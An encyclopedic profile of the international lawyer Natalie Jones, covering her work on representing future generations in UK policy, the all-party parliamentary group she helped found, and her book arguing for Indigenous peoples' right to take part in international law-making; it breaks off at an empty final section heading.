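# Natalie Jones: international lawyer and researcher on existential risk, future generations and climate policy

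## Legal training and career, from New Zealand to Cambridge and IISD

Natalie Jones is an international lawyer from New Zealand who works on climate policy, the rights of Indigenous peoples and the governance of catastrophic risk. Since 2022 she has been a policy advisor at the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), a self-described independent think tank that works on climate, nature and sustainable economies. Before that she was a research associate at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a University of Cambridge centre whose researchers study threats to the survival of humanity and civilisation.

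A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event or process that would kill roughly a tenth of humanity or more, or do comparable damage. Jones and two co-authors adopted that definition in a 2018 paper on future generations in UK policy-making. Existential risks are the subset that would end human civilisation or cause human extinction. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if civilisation survived.

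While much research on these risks concerns how likely a disaster is and what might cause it, Jones came to the subject by asking who gets a say when governments decide what to do. In an interview with CSER during the Covid-19 pandemic, she argued that policymakers who shut people out lose relevant information, weaken the legitimacy of their policies and tend to share the burdens unfairly. If she is right, excluding people makes wrong decisions about global risks more likely, and the rules on participation, which are largely a matter of law, affect how safe people are. She stated the link in the interview without offering evidence for it.

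### Physics, law and the High Court

Jones studied physics and law at the University of Canterbury in Christchurch while playing violin in a professional orchestra. She completed both degrees, a BSc and an LLB with honours, in 2012. She told CSER she wanted to put off specialising for as long as she could. In one semester near the end of her studies, she took courses in atmospheric dynamics, environmental law and Indigenous peoples' rights, and concluded that climate change needed several disciplines and was deeply linked to human rights and the loss of land. Around then, a large earthquake devastated the city. She concluded from this that policy responses can magnify a "natural" disaster, and that disasters tend to worsen existing inequalities.

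In 2013 the Aotearoa Youth Leadership Institute (AYLI), a New Zealand organisation that sent young people to UN meetings, published short profiles of its delegates. *United Nations Climate Change Conference* (2013) gives Jones's research topic as equity and power in the UN climate process, to be studied empirically. Jones was therefore already interested in who holds power in a negotiation before the Cambridge degrees and before any contact with CSER. The profile offers some support from the time, which is useful because people who explain their careers to an employer years later usually make them sound more orderly than they were.

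By then Jones was a judges' clerk, or research assistant to the judges, at the High Court in Christchurch. She had also recently co-founded Law for Change Canterbury, a group intended to help students use their legal skills for the community. She is admitted as a barrister and solicitor in New Zealand, where a single admission covers both roles. According to CSER, she also worked at the Parliamentary Counsel Office, which drafts New Zealand's legislation, at some point before she moved to Cambridge.

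### Youth delegate, 2013 to 2015

AYLI was preparing for COP 19, held in Warsaw in November 2013. The COPs are the yearly meetings of countries that have joined the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty on which later climate agreements are based. AYLI expected about 9,000 people to attend. Young people had gained formal status as a constituency in 2011, which let them address negotiators directly but not vote. In *Why hello, Warsaw*, a cheerful blog post written on arrival, Jones (2013) set out to learn what happens at the talks and what part the New Zealand government plays in them.

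Jones later told CSER that in Warsaw she had watched who was in the discussions and who was not, how the exclusion worked, and how it affected the text. Critics of the climate talks have long complained that the people hit first and worst by climate change did least to cause it, but Jones thought unfairness in the procedure itself got less attention. In an interview with the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law, Cambridge's research centre for the subject, she recalled farmers, trade unionists, women's groups and environmental organisations all trying to influence the talks. Indigenous peoples seemed different to her because they were there to exercise collective rights. That observation led to her doctoral thesis and, in 2024, to a book.

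Jones was a youth observer at the UNFCCC from 2013 to 2015, according to *Natalie Jones*, her Earth Negotiations Bulletin staff profile. Between conferences she left the High Court to work on climate finance at the Interamerican Association for Environmental Defense (AIDA), an environmental law organisation that works across Latin America. In July 2015 she was a legal intern at its Mexico City office and had just won one of eight places on the New Zealand Youth Delegation to COP 21 in Paris, the conference that adopted the Paris Agreement, according to Scoop's *UC alumni Paris bound for UN climate change conference*. Her job on the delegation was to run its website, mailing list and social media accounts and to get news of the talks into the New Zealand press. She told Scoop that climate change was "fundamentally entwined with issues of inequality, poverty and development".

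### Cambridge and the Earth Negotiations Bulletin

Jones went to Cambridge for a one-year LLM, a master's degree in law, most likely in 2015–16, since she was still in Mexico City in July 2015. She stayed for a doctorate in international law at Trinity College and wrote her thesis between 2016 and 2019. It examined who is entitled to a voice in intergovernmental organisations and how this relates to self-determination, the right of peoples to decide their political status and pursue their own development.

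During these years she was also a research assistant at the Lauterpacht Centre, and she has taught international law, human rights law, and EU and international environmental law at Cambridge. She interned with the Climate Litigation Network, part of Urgenda, the Dutch foundation that sued the Netherlands over its emissions and won. She also worked with the Stockholm Environment Institute on fossil fuel supply policy, which later became her full-time job. Her publications outside the thesis include work on waste regulation and the law on onshore wind farms.

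In 2017 Jones began writing for the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, IISD's reporting service on intergovernmental environmental negotiations. The Bulletin sends a small team to each meeting it covers. The writers attend the plenaries and any working sessions open to observers, note which countries support or oppose which wording, and publish a report on each day's talks. After the meeting they publish a longer summary with a short analysis. Delegates also read the daily reports, because a small delegation cannot cover all the sessions held at the same time.

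Hughes Hall, the Cambridge college where Jones is a By-Fellow, calls the Bulletin the de facto history of these negotiations and says she has reported on more than twenty UN meetings. She has covered climate change, biodiversity and sustainable development. Unlike activists, Bulletin writers have to record everybody's position without arguing for any. The work also let her observe negotiations closely while she was writing her thesis on participation.

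### How Jones entered the field

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with extreme risks from technology, published a question-and-answer profile titled *Natalie Jones*. It probably dates from around 2019, since Jones was still a doctoral student and cited Extinction Rebellion and the global school strikes among her reasons for hope. She said she got started in 2013 with youth activism against what she called the existential risk of climate change, and then did policy work. At Cambridge she then helped lead a research project on representing future generations in policymaking, which was part of Future of Sentience, a student society affiliated with CSER.

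The project grew into an all-party parliamentary group (APPG), an informal cross-party group of members of the UK Parliament with a shared interest. Cambridge students created the APPG for Future Generations in October 2017, and parliamentarians, academics and industry leaders launched it in January 2018. Jones co-coordinated its secretariat, which was based at CSER (CSER, 2018), and became a CSER research affiliate while still a student. In a later interview with the centre, she said that the parliamentary work brought her into contact with its scholars and that their interdisciplinary approach attracted her. Her connection to CSER therefore came from a student society's project rather than her doctorate, although the doctorate was closer to her later work there.

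Elsewhere in the profile, Jones called the field male-heavy and urged women to enter it anyway. When asked what she disliked about the work, she mentioned worrying about insect loss, but said she would probably worry about it in any job.

Her use of "existential risk" for climate change is looser than the definition above. Researchers disagree about whether warming could end civilisation, as opposed to killing and displacing very large numbers of people. By the time of the CSER interview, Jones was instead asking *for whom* a risk is existential. She said that many people have long faced dire risks that a few others did much to create. Readers who hold to the strict definition will think this changes the subject, since a people can lose everything while humanity survives. Jones would presumably reply that the strict definition leaves out such losses.

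### Research associate at CSER

CSER's profile of Jones does not date her research post. She took it up after her doctorate, so in 2019 at the earliest, and she held it when she gave the interview, which mentions lockdown and orchestra rehearsals that could not go ahead. She joined IISD in 2022, so the post lasted about three years at most.

Jones described three strands of her work at CSER. First, she turned her thesis into a book, which took up much of her time between late 2020 and 2022. Second, she applied the thesis's question about participation to existential risks, studying who takes part in making policy on them, who should but does not, and why. Third, she helped colleagues set up a stream of research on global justice, meaning fairness between and within countries in who causes a harm, who suffers it and who pays to prevent it. CSER's profile also lists a project on how governments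 discuss fossil fuel production in the documents they submit under the Paris Agreement. Jones was considering a large project on the global financial system and existential risk too, but would say little about it for fear of jinxing it. She left academic research for IISD soon afterwards.

Jones also co-edited a special section of *The Journal of Development Studies*, published in 2021, on population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that deals with how many people there should be and what anyone may do to influence the number. Her fellow editors were SJ Beard, a CSER philosopher, and the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta. The editors wanted to bring demographers and philosophers together on a topic they believed academics neglect and the public discusses mostly through culture-war divisions. Jones co-wrote the introduction. Other scholars wrote the four papers, which give an idea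 of the debate the editors wanted.

Diana Coole traced how population policy became taboo among progressives. She dated this change to between 1974 and 1994, a period that included three intergovernmental conferences on population, in Bucharest, Mexico City and Cairo, and attributed it to the rise of neoliberalism, the Cold War, postcolonial tensions and the women's movement. Cripps (2021), in *Population Ethics for an Imperfect World*, examined the moral assumptions behind common claims about the planet's carrying capacity and optimal population. She proposed a framework that puts basic justice first and accepts that some trade-offs will remain. Martin Kolk pointed out that by 2020 countries with fewer than 2.25 births per woman would hold more than three quarters of the world's people, so a debate limited to poor countries with high birth rates leaves out most of humanity.

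In the paper most directly relevant to climate policy, Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears concluded that lower fertility could do little to limit warming, according to the abstract that CSER reproduces. The reason is population momentum. Where a large share of people are young, the population keeps growing for decades after birth rates fall, because the young have yet to have children. Budolfson and Spears imagined a policy that moved the whole world to replacement-level fertility and mortality overnight. There would still be more than 9 billion people in 2060, and in their climate-economy model peak warming fell from 7.1°C to 6.4°C. Both temperatures are very high because they tested population policy on its own. The relevant result is therefore the 0.7°C difference, and no real government programme could achieve even that much.

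### IISD and present posts

At IISD, Jones works in the Energy Program on the managed phase-out of oil and gas production. She told the Lauterpacht Centre that the job combines research with advocacy, and she spends much of her time talking to policymakers and much of the rest on reports and data. She called it a timely change from academia, though she sometimes misses the uninterrupted hours in the library.

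Institutional web pages differ on Jones's current positions. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin still lists her as a postdoctoral researcher at CSER, which is out of date. CSER gives her IISD title as Policy Advisor, Sustainable Energy Supply, and also lists an affiliation with the Stockholm Environment Institute. Her employer's page, IISD's *Natalie Jones*, gives her title only as "Policy Advisor" and describes her as a continuing research affiliate of CSER who works from London. She is therefore no longer on CSER's staff but remains an affiliate, much the same standing she had there as a student.

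The strongest recent evidence that Jones works at IISD is its July 2026 submission to the Belém Mission to 1.5, which names her as the first of two contacts (IISD 2026). The presidencies of three successive UN climate conferences run the mission to make national climate plans more ambitious and help countries carry them out. The latest evidence of her By-Fellowship at Hughes Hall, an associate grade of college fellowship, is the Cambridge International Law Journal's *Academic Review Board*, which in August 2026 still listed her as both By-Fellow and IISD policy advisor. The By-Fellowship is less certain than the job because a journal can leave such a list unchanged for years.

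## Representing future generations in the UK Parliament

The student project that led to the all-party group also produced a paper, which Jones wrote with Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, who according to CSER also belonged to the Future of Sentience Society. They presented the work in 2016 at a Cambridge conference on catastrophic risk, and the journal *Futures* published it in February 2018 as *Representation of future generations in United Kingdom policy-making* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2018). It reappeared as a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Jones, O'Brien and Ryan, 2024).

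One of the paper's two premises, the political one, is that governments focus on the near term, a habit the paper calls presentism, and so neglect catastrophic risks. A country that pays to reduce such a risk gets only a small share of the benefit, because everyone else becomes safer too. Many of the people who would benefit do not exist yet, so they cannot vote for the spending.

The other premise, a moral one, is that society considers the rights and interests of future people important. Jones and colleagues do not argue for this at length. They acknowledge a well-known difficulty that the philosopher Derek Parfit set out in 1984. A large policy changes who has children with whom and when, so the people who later suffer from it would never have been born without it, and it is hard to say that it made them worse off. They reply only that several theories of justice between generations may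 support the assumption. That is reasonable in a paper about institutions, but it will not persuade anyone who rejects the premise.

### Six institutions

To find out what works, the paper compares six public bodies that represent future generations. Jones and colleagues judge each body by its impact on present decisions, whether it gets politicians and the public discussing future generations, and how long it lasts. They admit that "impact" is vague because the bodies do such different things.

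| Body | Dates | Main powers | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland: Committee for the Future | 1993– | Research and advice, as a standing committee of parliament | Still running |
| Israel: Commission for Future Generations | 2001–2006 | Could propose bills and in effect veto them | Lapsed after one term |
| Scotland: Futures Forum | 2005– | Research, events and public debate | Still running |
| Hungary: Commissioner for Future Generations | 2008–2012 | Investigated complaints, went to court, could call for a halt to environmental damage | Merged into another office with far fewer powers |
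| Singapore: Centre for Strategic Futures | 2009– | Research and training for the civil service | Still running |
| Wales: Future Generations Commissioner | 2016– | Reviews public bodies and makes recommendations | Too new for the paper to judge |

The paper rates Finland's committee highest. It has 17 members, drawn from all parties in proportion to their seats, and responds to a report on the country's future that the prime minister commissions every four years. It has little formal power over legislation, but the government has tended to adopt its responses. The paper attributes the committee's success to cross-party support from the start, an existing Finnish tradition of futures research, and MPs' informal influence over their colleagues.

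Hungary's commissioner had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental protection or nature conservation who had not belonged to a political party in the previous four years. The office brought more than 200 substantive cases a year and won many of them. But its remit was narrow because it came from the constitutional right to a healthy environment, and much of its work was answering individual complaints.

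Singapore's centre sits in the prime minister's office and teaches officials to look for "weak signals" of large changes, a method well suited to improbable disasters. Jones and colleagues doubt that Britain could copy it, because one party has governed Singapore for half a century and its ministers can plan far ahead without much fear of losing office. Scotland's forum held more than 100 events between 2011 and 2016, but Jones and colleagues could not tell whether the events had changed any policy.

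### Does power shorten an institution's life?

Jones and colleagues see a dilemma in these cases. Politicians got rid of the bodies with strong powers, while the bodies they tolerate may be too weak to protect anyone. Jones and colleagues put feasibility first, because they think a small step is better than none and may make larger ones possible. They acknowledge that their proposals may not be nearly enough.

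The evidence for the first half of the dilemma is weak. Only two of the six bodies had strong powers, and both had other problems. Israel's commission is the better example, because members of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, complained that it had too much authority to interfere in their work. But its mandate was only five years, and money was apparently the reason no second commissioner was appointed.

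In Hungary, the change came with a new constitution, drafted by the newly elected Fidesz party, which merged four commissioners on different subjects into one. Irritation with the environmental commissioner would not explain why the other three posts were merged too. The office also did not disappear completely. Angus Hanton, co-founder of a think tank on fairness between generations, attended the launch of the UK group in January 2018 and, in *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations*, describes a speech by a head of department at the office of Hungary's Ombudsman for Future Generations.

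Britain's Sustainable Development Commission could analyse departments' plans and respond to consultations, often critically, but it could not block anything. The government abolished it in 2010. Jones and colleagues suspect that its criticism had annoyed ministers. If so, keeping a body weak does not protect it from abolition. They also note that the commission had no independent basis in statute. Welsh politicians learned from this and established their own commissioner in legislation.

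The paper's measures of success can also conflict. Four years of winning court cases might do more for future people than several decades of seminars, but the paper has no way to weigh the two. Because it treats longevity as essential, it perhaps overstates the Hungarian office's failure.

Public bodies in Wales can decline to follow the commissioner's recommendations. The paper's table describes the recommendations as binding, which would make the commissioner a powerful body that has so far survived. Under section 22 of the *Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015*, a public body must take "all reasonable steps" to follow a recommendation that the commissioner makes after a review, unless it is satisfied that it has good reason not to or decides on another course of action. It must publish a response either way, and must give its reasons if it does not follow the recommendation.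 The official explanatory notes, *Sections 20 to 22*, confirm that a body may disregard all or part of a recommendation.

Lawyers call this kind of rule "comply or explain". Correcting the error helps the paper's argument, since Wales no longer looks like an exception to it. The correction also shows that a legal duty to answer in public is an option between advice that ministers can ignore and a veto they will resent.

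### What the paper recommended

Jones and colleagues had to fit their proposals to a constitution in which no statute outranks another and any parliament can repeal what an earlier one passed. They could not entrench a commissioner as Hungary had tried to. They looked instead for places where custom and cross-party support might protect an institution, and made seven recommendations:

- (a) MPs and peers should form an all-party parliamentary group on future generations.
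- (b) A new law should require the explanatory note that accompanies each government bill to describe the bill's long-term risks.
- (c) Research institutes and think tanks that study the future should form an expert panel to advise the government.
- (d) If Parliament passes a British Bill of Rights, then under discussion, it should include rights between generations.
- (e) In the longer term, Parliament should create a joint committee on future generations.
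- (f) Any such institution should have an explicit mandate to consider existential risks from technology as well as environmental sustainability.
- (g) Civil society should build strong cross-party support for all this.

The joint committee, the most ambitious item, would check every government bill against the rights and interests of future generations, as the Joint Committee on Human Rights does for human rights, and examine how departments take those interests into account. The summary at the head of the reprint and the highlights on CSER's page for the original both call it a "select committee", but the text explains the difference and argues for a joint committee, which has members from both the Commons and the Lords. The paper mentions a sub-committee of a select committee only as an alternative.

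Recommendation (f) is the paper's largest departure from earlier work on future generations, which dealt mainly with climate change, resources and biodiversity. It was made with technologies such as synthetic biology, geoengineering and artificial intelligence in mind. In arguing for it, the paper says that only Israel's commission had a mandate covering technological risk and that the other institutions considered only environmental risks. This contradicts the paper's own account, in which Finland's committee must cover the effects of technology on society and Singapore's centre studied automation. The mistake does not undermine the recommendation, because none of the six institutions had a mandate that named existential risk. Israel's came closest, with a reference to harm from genetic engineering and other technologies.

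The paper also considers and rejects a bolder plan, the philosopher Rupert Read's proposal for a "third house" of Parliament made up of guardians chosen by lot, like a jury. The guardians could veto new laws that threatened the basic needs of future people and force a review of old ones. Jones and colleagues object that institutions with veto powers did not last, and they share another writer's concerns about choosing the guardians by lot. The first objection depends on a single case, because Israel's was the only one of the six bodies that could veto legislation. They could have made the simpler objection that MPs would have to vote for a body that could overrule them.

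Two milder ideas were no more promising. An annual Commons debate risked becoming a token gesture that made members complacent, and a royal commission would normally report on one question and then close.

### The all-party group

Recommendation (a) was the easiest to carry out because, according to the paper, it needed only ten interested parliamentarians. The group registered in October 2017, before the paper was formally published. Its first chair was the Labour MP Daniel Zeichner, and its officers included the astronomer Martin Rees, a member of the Lords and co-founder of CSER. Jones and Tildy Stokes were coordinators in its secretariat. In April 2018 the Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development's *All parties for tomorrow* traced the group largely to the paper, supporting Jones and CSER's own account of the link.

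CSER reported that Jones said at the launch on 22 January 2018 that future generations "have neither a voice nor a vote". The Cambridge political theorist David Runciman supported the cause but questioned the method. According to Hanton, Runciman argued that the most important decisions are always contentious, and that anyone who seeks consensus on this one will be drowned out. This is a serious objection to a strategy that relies on cross-party agreement. Hanton also noticed that no speaker mentioned housing, pensions or public debt, where today's older and younger voters have opposing interests.

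Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019. By then it had 23 members and held an event about every three months, attended by many outside guests but few parliamentarians. Sam Hilton, a former civil servant, and Caroline Baylon, who had worked in defence and foresight, then took over as paid staff, so the later results are mostly theirs rather than Jones's.

The APPG for Future Generations put its costs at about £38,000 for the 15 months to May 2020, enough for roughly one full-time post. In the next 13 months it spent £63,500 and grew to 108 members (Brian and Hilton, 2021, *APPG for Future Generations Impact report*). Most of the named funders have ties to existential risk research or to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. The EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, lists funding of more than $250,000 from the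 Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds by June 2022.

One of the paper's measures of the group's performance was public dialogue, which the group's staff tracked by counting how often the phrase "future generations" came up in parliamentary debates. By mid-2021 the rate was about 3.6 times the 2013 rate, though the staff accepted that part of the rise had nothing to do with their work.

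The group's staff claimed three successes. Working with Rees, the group persuaded the House of Lords in 2020 to set up a one-year committee on how the country assesses and plans for risks. In March 2021, a few weeks after the group launched a paper on risk assessment, the government promised to review its approach to the subject. In Scotland, the governing party promised a law requiring public bodies to consider the long term, after a vice-chair of the group took a resolution to the party's conference. Brian and Hilton calculated that the group produced one major policy success for every £35,000 it spent. The charity evaluator Founders Pledge recommended the group to donors in *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*, based on much the same list of successes.

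Hilton later rated these results lower in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review and personal retrospective*, posted under a username (weeatquince, 2025), which reviewed what had become of each promise. In 2021 the group had credited itself with 95% of the outside work behind the Scottish commitment. He cut this to 45% because other organisations had kept up the pressure, and lowered the impact from medium to low because a Scottish commissioner looked unlikely. For the work on risk, he reduced the group's share to 50% and the impact from high to medium. The government's public risk register had become more detailed and covered a longer period for some risks, but it still left out very unlikely disasters such as a supervolcano, and the rules on spending for long-term resilience had not changed.

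These are one insider's estimates, which outsiders could not easily check. But Hilton had no obvious reason to make his own record look worse, so the lower figures are more credible than the earlier ones. They also weaken the £35,000 claim, which was based on counting promises as successes before anyone had kept them.

The group did worst on longevity. Baylon was its only full-time employee when a family emergency took her to the United States in early 2024. The group had no money to hire cover, and it lost its registration in March 2024. It registered again and resumed events in November 2025, with new officers and Baylon's support. Hilton has left. In December 2025 the group had still not published its lengthy inquiry into long-term policy-making, which took evidence from former ministers and heads of the civil service. The paper had warned that an all-party group needs outside support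 to work effectively, but it paid less attention to the risk that a body with no powers could collapse even if no politician opposed it.

### The Future Generations Bill

The group's most public campaign was for a bill that John Bird, founder of *The Big Issue* and the group's co-chair, introduced in the House of Lords. It would have set national wellbeing goals, required an assessment of how each policy change affects future generations, and created a UK commissioner and a joint parliamentary committee. CSER posted Geraghty's (2020) report of the parliamentary launch, *Future Generations Bill is “the start of a movement”*, and noted that the bill draws on CSER research, including the paper by Jones, O'Brien and Ryan.

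The joint committee matches recommendation (e), and the assessments resemble a stronger form of (b). But the bill was modelled mainly on the Welsh Act, and its commissioner goes beyond anything in the paper. The paper had advised against giving such representatives substantive powers at first. It is reasonable to call the paper one of several sources for the bill.

In March 2020 the government said it could not support the bill as it stood. The group's staff helped redraft it to appeal to a Parliament with a large Conservative majority. In 2021 Bird introduced a new version in the Lords, and the Conservative MP Simon Fell took a version forward in the Commons. By that October, when Brian and Hilton reported, the Lords bill had reached committee stage. They pointed out that bills from individual members rarely become law, and suggested putting less effort into this one and more into smaller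 changes in the same direction.

### The 2026 campaign for a Committee for the Future

The idea of a parliamentary committee reappeared in a 2024 report on national strategy by the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees. The report recommended a Committee for the Future, an annual report on long-term trends, and assessments of how policies affect different generations, according to a specialist adviser to the inquiry writing in the School of International Futures' *Politicians, Future Generations and protecting Democracy*.

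On 17 March 2026 politicians and campaigners met at the House of Commons to press for the committee. *Why long-term national strategy is mission-critical for British democracy* (Davies-Tyrie, Singh and Zuzarte Tully, 2026) sets out the case on behalf of a coalition of more than twenty organisations and says that Parliament could create the committee within the year. It would scrutinise government strategy across departments and keep working from one election to the next, which makes it closer to Finland's committee than to the bill-by-bill checks in recommendation (e). The UK Youth Climate Coalition's *Giving Youth a Voice in Our Future* (2026) supports the plan but calls for young people to help design the committee and take part in it from the start. Several of the people surveyed for it also asked for a Future Generations Act.

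None of these campaign documents cites the 2018 paper. Davies-Tyrie and colleagues credit the Liaison Committee and a civil servant's *National Strategy Playbook*, and point to Finland's example. They list "establishing an APPG" among the next steps, without mentioning the one that had re-registered four months earlier. The campaign is linked to that all-party group through the School of International Futures, a coalition member that once ran a pilot with the group in which citizens checked proposed laws for long-term effects. In 2025 the School also took over the work of the foundation that had welcomed the group in 2018. People in the campaign may well know the paper, but the similarity between the proposals could equally come from Finland, which had its committee 25 years before the paper appeared.

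## Indigenous peoples' right to take part in international governance

In her largest piece of scholarship, Jones argues that Indigenous peoples, such as the Māori, the Inuit and the Sámi, have a good claim to the right to speak for themselves when governments make international rules. She made the argument first in her Cambridge doctoral thesis, *Towards a right of peoples to participation in global governance*, then in a *British Yearbook of International Law* article, *Self-Determination and the Right of Peoples to Participate in International Law-Making*, and at full length in her 2024 book. She told the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law that the book took about seven years from conception to publication. Its structure differs considerably from that of the thesis.

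### From delegation sizes to peoples' rights

A week into the 2013 Warsaw climate conference, Jones wrote in *On Equity* (2013) that the talks, though complex, were about fairness, and above all about who should do what. About a year later, in *Equity and power in the UNFCCC process*, she tried to measure the unfairness by comparing the size of each country's delegation with its GDP, vulnerability to climate change and historic emissions. Rich countries and large historic emitters sent the most people. The 15 most vulnerable countries sent far smaller delegations than the 15 least vulnerable, though the relationship between vulnerability and delegation size was weak across all countries.

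She did not adjust these comparisons for population, and they overlap because big economies tend to have high past emissions. Her account of how small delegations lose out is more persuasive. Poorer delegations miss sessions that clash, and they often miss the end of the last session because it overruns into the weekend and they cannot afford to change their flights. Negotiators then settle important points in a huddle, with the influential countries at its centre.

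Jones proposed a right to "meaningful participation" in the talks for all countries "at the very least", and added that it could arguably extend to young people and Indigenous peoples. She also complained that international law had no conception of procedural fairness in decision-making. Her idea was at first mainly about states, but in her doctorate she looked for a legal basis for giving such a right to peoples without a state of their own.

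Indigenous peoples were excluded from international governance long before the climate talks. Jones's *Self-Determination as Voice* begins in the 1920s with Deskaheh, a leader of the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) Confederacy, who travelled to Geneva to seek membership of the League of Nations and appeal against Canada's treaty violations. Persia, Panama, Estonia and Ireland wanted the international court of the day to give an opinion, but Canada and Britain objected, and the League never heard him. The League also turned away Māori leaders who came the next year about the Treaty of Waitangi, their 1840 agreement with the British Crown.

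Many international organisations now have procedures for including Indigenous representatives. Jones asked whether governments include them as a favour or because the law requires it.

### The argument from self-determination

The book's first chapter, *Participation in International Governance and the Logic of Self-Determination*, sets out the reasoning that the Yearbook article introduced. It begins with how self-determination has changed its meaning several times. Before 1945 it was a political principle. The UN Charter made it a legal principle but attached no duties to it. In 1960 the General Assembly declared that colonised peoples were entitled to independence. Two human rights treaties of 1966 then extended the right to domestic matters, including a people's freedom to choose its rulers.

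Decolonisation left out Indigenous peoples. The UN applied it to overseas colonies, and the new states kept the colonial borders, so Indigenous peoples living within them merely changed rulers. States did not widely recognise until 2007 that Indigenous peoples also have a right to self-determination.

Jones finds that each new rule in this history responded to a relationship in which someone dominated, subjugated or exploited a people. On this reading, independence was the remedy for colonial rule and only part of self-determination. If a new kind of domination appears, the law should develop a new remedy.

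She then argues that international organisations, and groups of states acting together, dominate Indigenous peoples. Her definition of domination comes from the political theorists Philip Pettit and Iris Marion Young. One agent dominates another if it can interfere with the other's choices arbitrarily, meaning without considering the other's interests or opinions, even if it never does so.

Her clearest example of actual harm is a European ban on importing products made from seal pups. Lawmakers accepted in the directive's preamble that traditional Inuit hunting did not harm the seals. The European market for seal fur collapsed anyway, and the Inuit lost cash income they depended on. A later version made an exception for Inuit hunting, but by then the market was gone. Canadian Inuit had no vote in any of the countries that made the rule.

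The example is strong, but the European Union is unusual among international organisations because its laws bind directly. Most of the bodies Jones discusses draft standards or advise. The definition of domination is also very wide. It covers trade negotiators who can interfere arbitrarily with the lives of dairy farmers, yet dairy farmers have no right of self-determination. Domination alone is therefore not enough to establish the new right. The argument also depends on Indigenous peoples being *peoples* in the legal sense, which states accepted in 2007.

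An obvious reply is that Indigenous peoples can influence their own governments, which then speak for them abroad. A voice at both levels would give them "two bites of the apple". Jones accepts that a state can sometimes represent a people well, for instance when their interests broadly coincide and the people has consented. She gives several reasons why this usually fails:

- A government must balance many domestic interests, and a small people will usually be outvoted.
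- Ministers and officials conduct foreign policy, often with little supervision from parliament.
- Some states are not democracies, and some democracies do not let Indigenous peoples govern themselves in practice.
- The Sámi live in four countries and so do the Inuit, and no one government can speak for the whole people.
- Peoples in different countries may share an interest that each government separately trades away.
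- Secretariats and executive boards make some decisions without most member states present.

Many Indigenous peoples attend as non-governmental organisations (NGOs), but Jones argues that NGOs have no right of self-determination, and that a system open to any organisation favours the well funded, which is why more NGOs come from rich countries than from poor ones. Consultative status with the UN's Economic and Social Council also requires a headquarters, an executive officer, a written constitution and a financial statement. Some Indigenous institutions work from oral tradition and have none of these. Others govern a territory and object to calling themselves "non-governmental". The Saami Council and Canada's Assembly of First Nations nevertheless have the status.

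Jones concludes that self-determination calls for a further right, held by peoples collectively, to take part in international decisions that concern their self-determination. This is an argument about what the law should contain, and she recognises that she must still find this right in a source of law that states accept.

### Custom and the UN Declaration

Where no treaty settles a question, lawyers turn to customary international law, the unwritten rules that states create by their conduct. Nicholson (2024) explains in *An Indigenous Right to Be Heard on the International Stage?*, a review of the book, that a customary rule has two elements. The first is a general practice, which must be widespread, representative and consistent. The second is acceptance of that practice as law, or *opinio juris*. Governments everywhere roll out a red carpet for visiting presidents, but this is not customary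 law because none believes that the law requires it. Evidence of what states believe must come from their speeches, diplomatic notes, court judgments and similar material.

The document closest to Jones's proposed right is the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in September 2007. It gives Indigenous peoples a right to self-determination but rules out any reading that would allow existing states to be broken up. Article 41 calls for UN bodies and other intergovernmental organisations to help put the Declaration into effect, and for "ways and means of ensuring participation of indigenous peoples on issues affecting them".

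The Declaration is not a treaty and does not bind anyone by itself. Some of its articles may restate customary rules, which are binding, but lawyers have to establish this article by article. An expert study for the UN (2024) reported a growing argument that parts of the Declaration are already custom, and cited the International Law Association's finding that several key provisions match existing duties of states. But according to Nicholson, the prevailing view has been that Article 41 is not custom. He quotes two commentators, Willem van Genugten and Federico Lenzerini, who pointed out that the article does not use the word "right" and places its duties on organisations rather than states, though they thought it might develop into something stronger.

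### Practice from 1982 to 2022

Much of the book surveys what states and organisations have done. The third chapter, *The Proliferation of Indigenous Peoples’ Participation, 1982–2007* (2024), starts with the Working Group on Indigenous Populations, which the UN set up in 1982 at the lowest level of its hierarchy. Indigenous representatives then took part in negotiations on an International Labour Organization convention and in UN conferences and expert workshops. In 2000 the UN created a Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues. Similar arrangements appeared in biodiversity and intellectual property talks, in development institutions such as the World Bank, and in regional bodies in the Arctic and Latin America.

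The trend intensified after the Declaration. Jones (2024), in *Emerging Legal Status?*, follows it to 2022 and finds that some organisations adopted arrangements for Indigenous participation for the first time, while others strengthened the ones they had. Her cases include UNESCO and the UN's Committee on Food Security. States and organisations also began to cite the Declaration as the reason for these changes, which matters for *opinio juris*. However, obstacles to full participation remained in nearly all cases.

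The book finds that Indigenous peoples tend to participate less in bodies that have more power. States usually keep the final decision, even when the discussion before it was equal, and many Indigenous representatives struggle to pay for travel. Jones used meeting records, rules, speeches and available first-person accounts, but did not interview participants. She can therefore show what access the rules gave, but is less able to show how much influence anyone had in meetings.

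Indigenous peoples' participation shrinks as the stakes rise, which counts against the claim that it is becoming a legal duty. Governments that felt bound to hear Indigenous peoples would presumably also do so when the stakes were high, so the practice looks more like a courtesy. Jones also found that officials mainly defend participation as useful, because Indigenous knowledge helps an organisation meet its goals. A government can invite people for their useful advice without accepting that the law requires the invitation.

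### How the claim changed

Between her thesis and her book, Jones came to see the law as more favourable to this right, but she narrowed the group she claimed it for.

| Work | Who holds the right | What it covers | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thesis | Peoples | Global governance that affects them | "Not (yet)" law, though a standard of conduct is emerging |
| Yearbook article | Peoples | International law-making | Justified by the logic of self-determination |
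| Book | Indigenous peoples | International governance, including law-making, policy and other decisions | Arguably custom, or becoming so |

The thesis and the book conflict less than they seem to. Most of the practice Jones collected involves Indigenous peoples, so it supports a customary right for them better than one for all peoples. The book could also draw on a few more years of practice.

Its conclusion is more cautious in some places than in others. In a passage Nicholson quotes, Jones says it is "arguable that a rule of custom" exists "or is at least emerging". The published summary of the last chapter, Jones (2024), in *Conclusion*, refers to "the conclusion that the right is part of customary international law". The more cautious wording fits the evidence better.

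### The climate platform as a test

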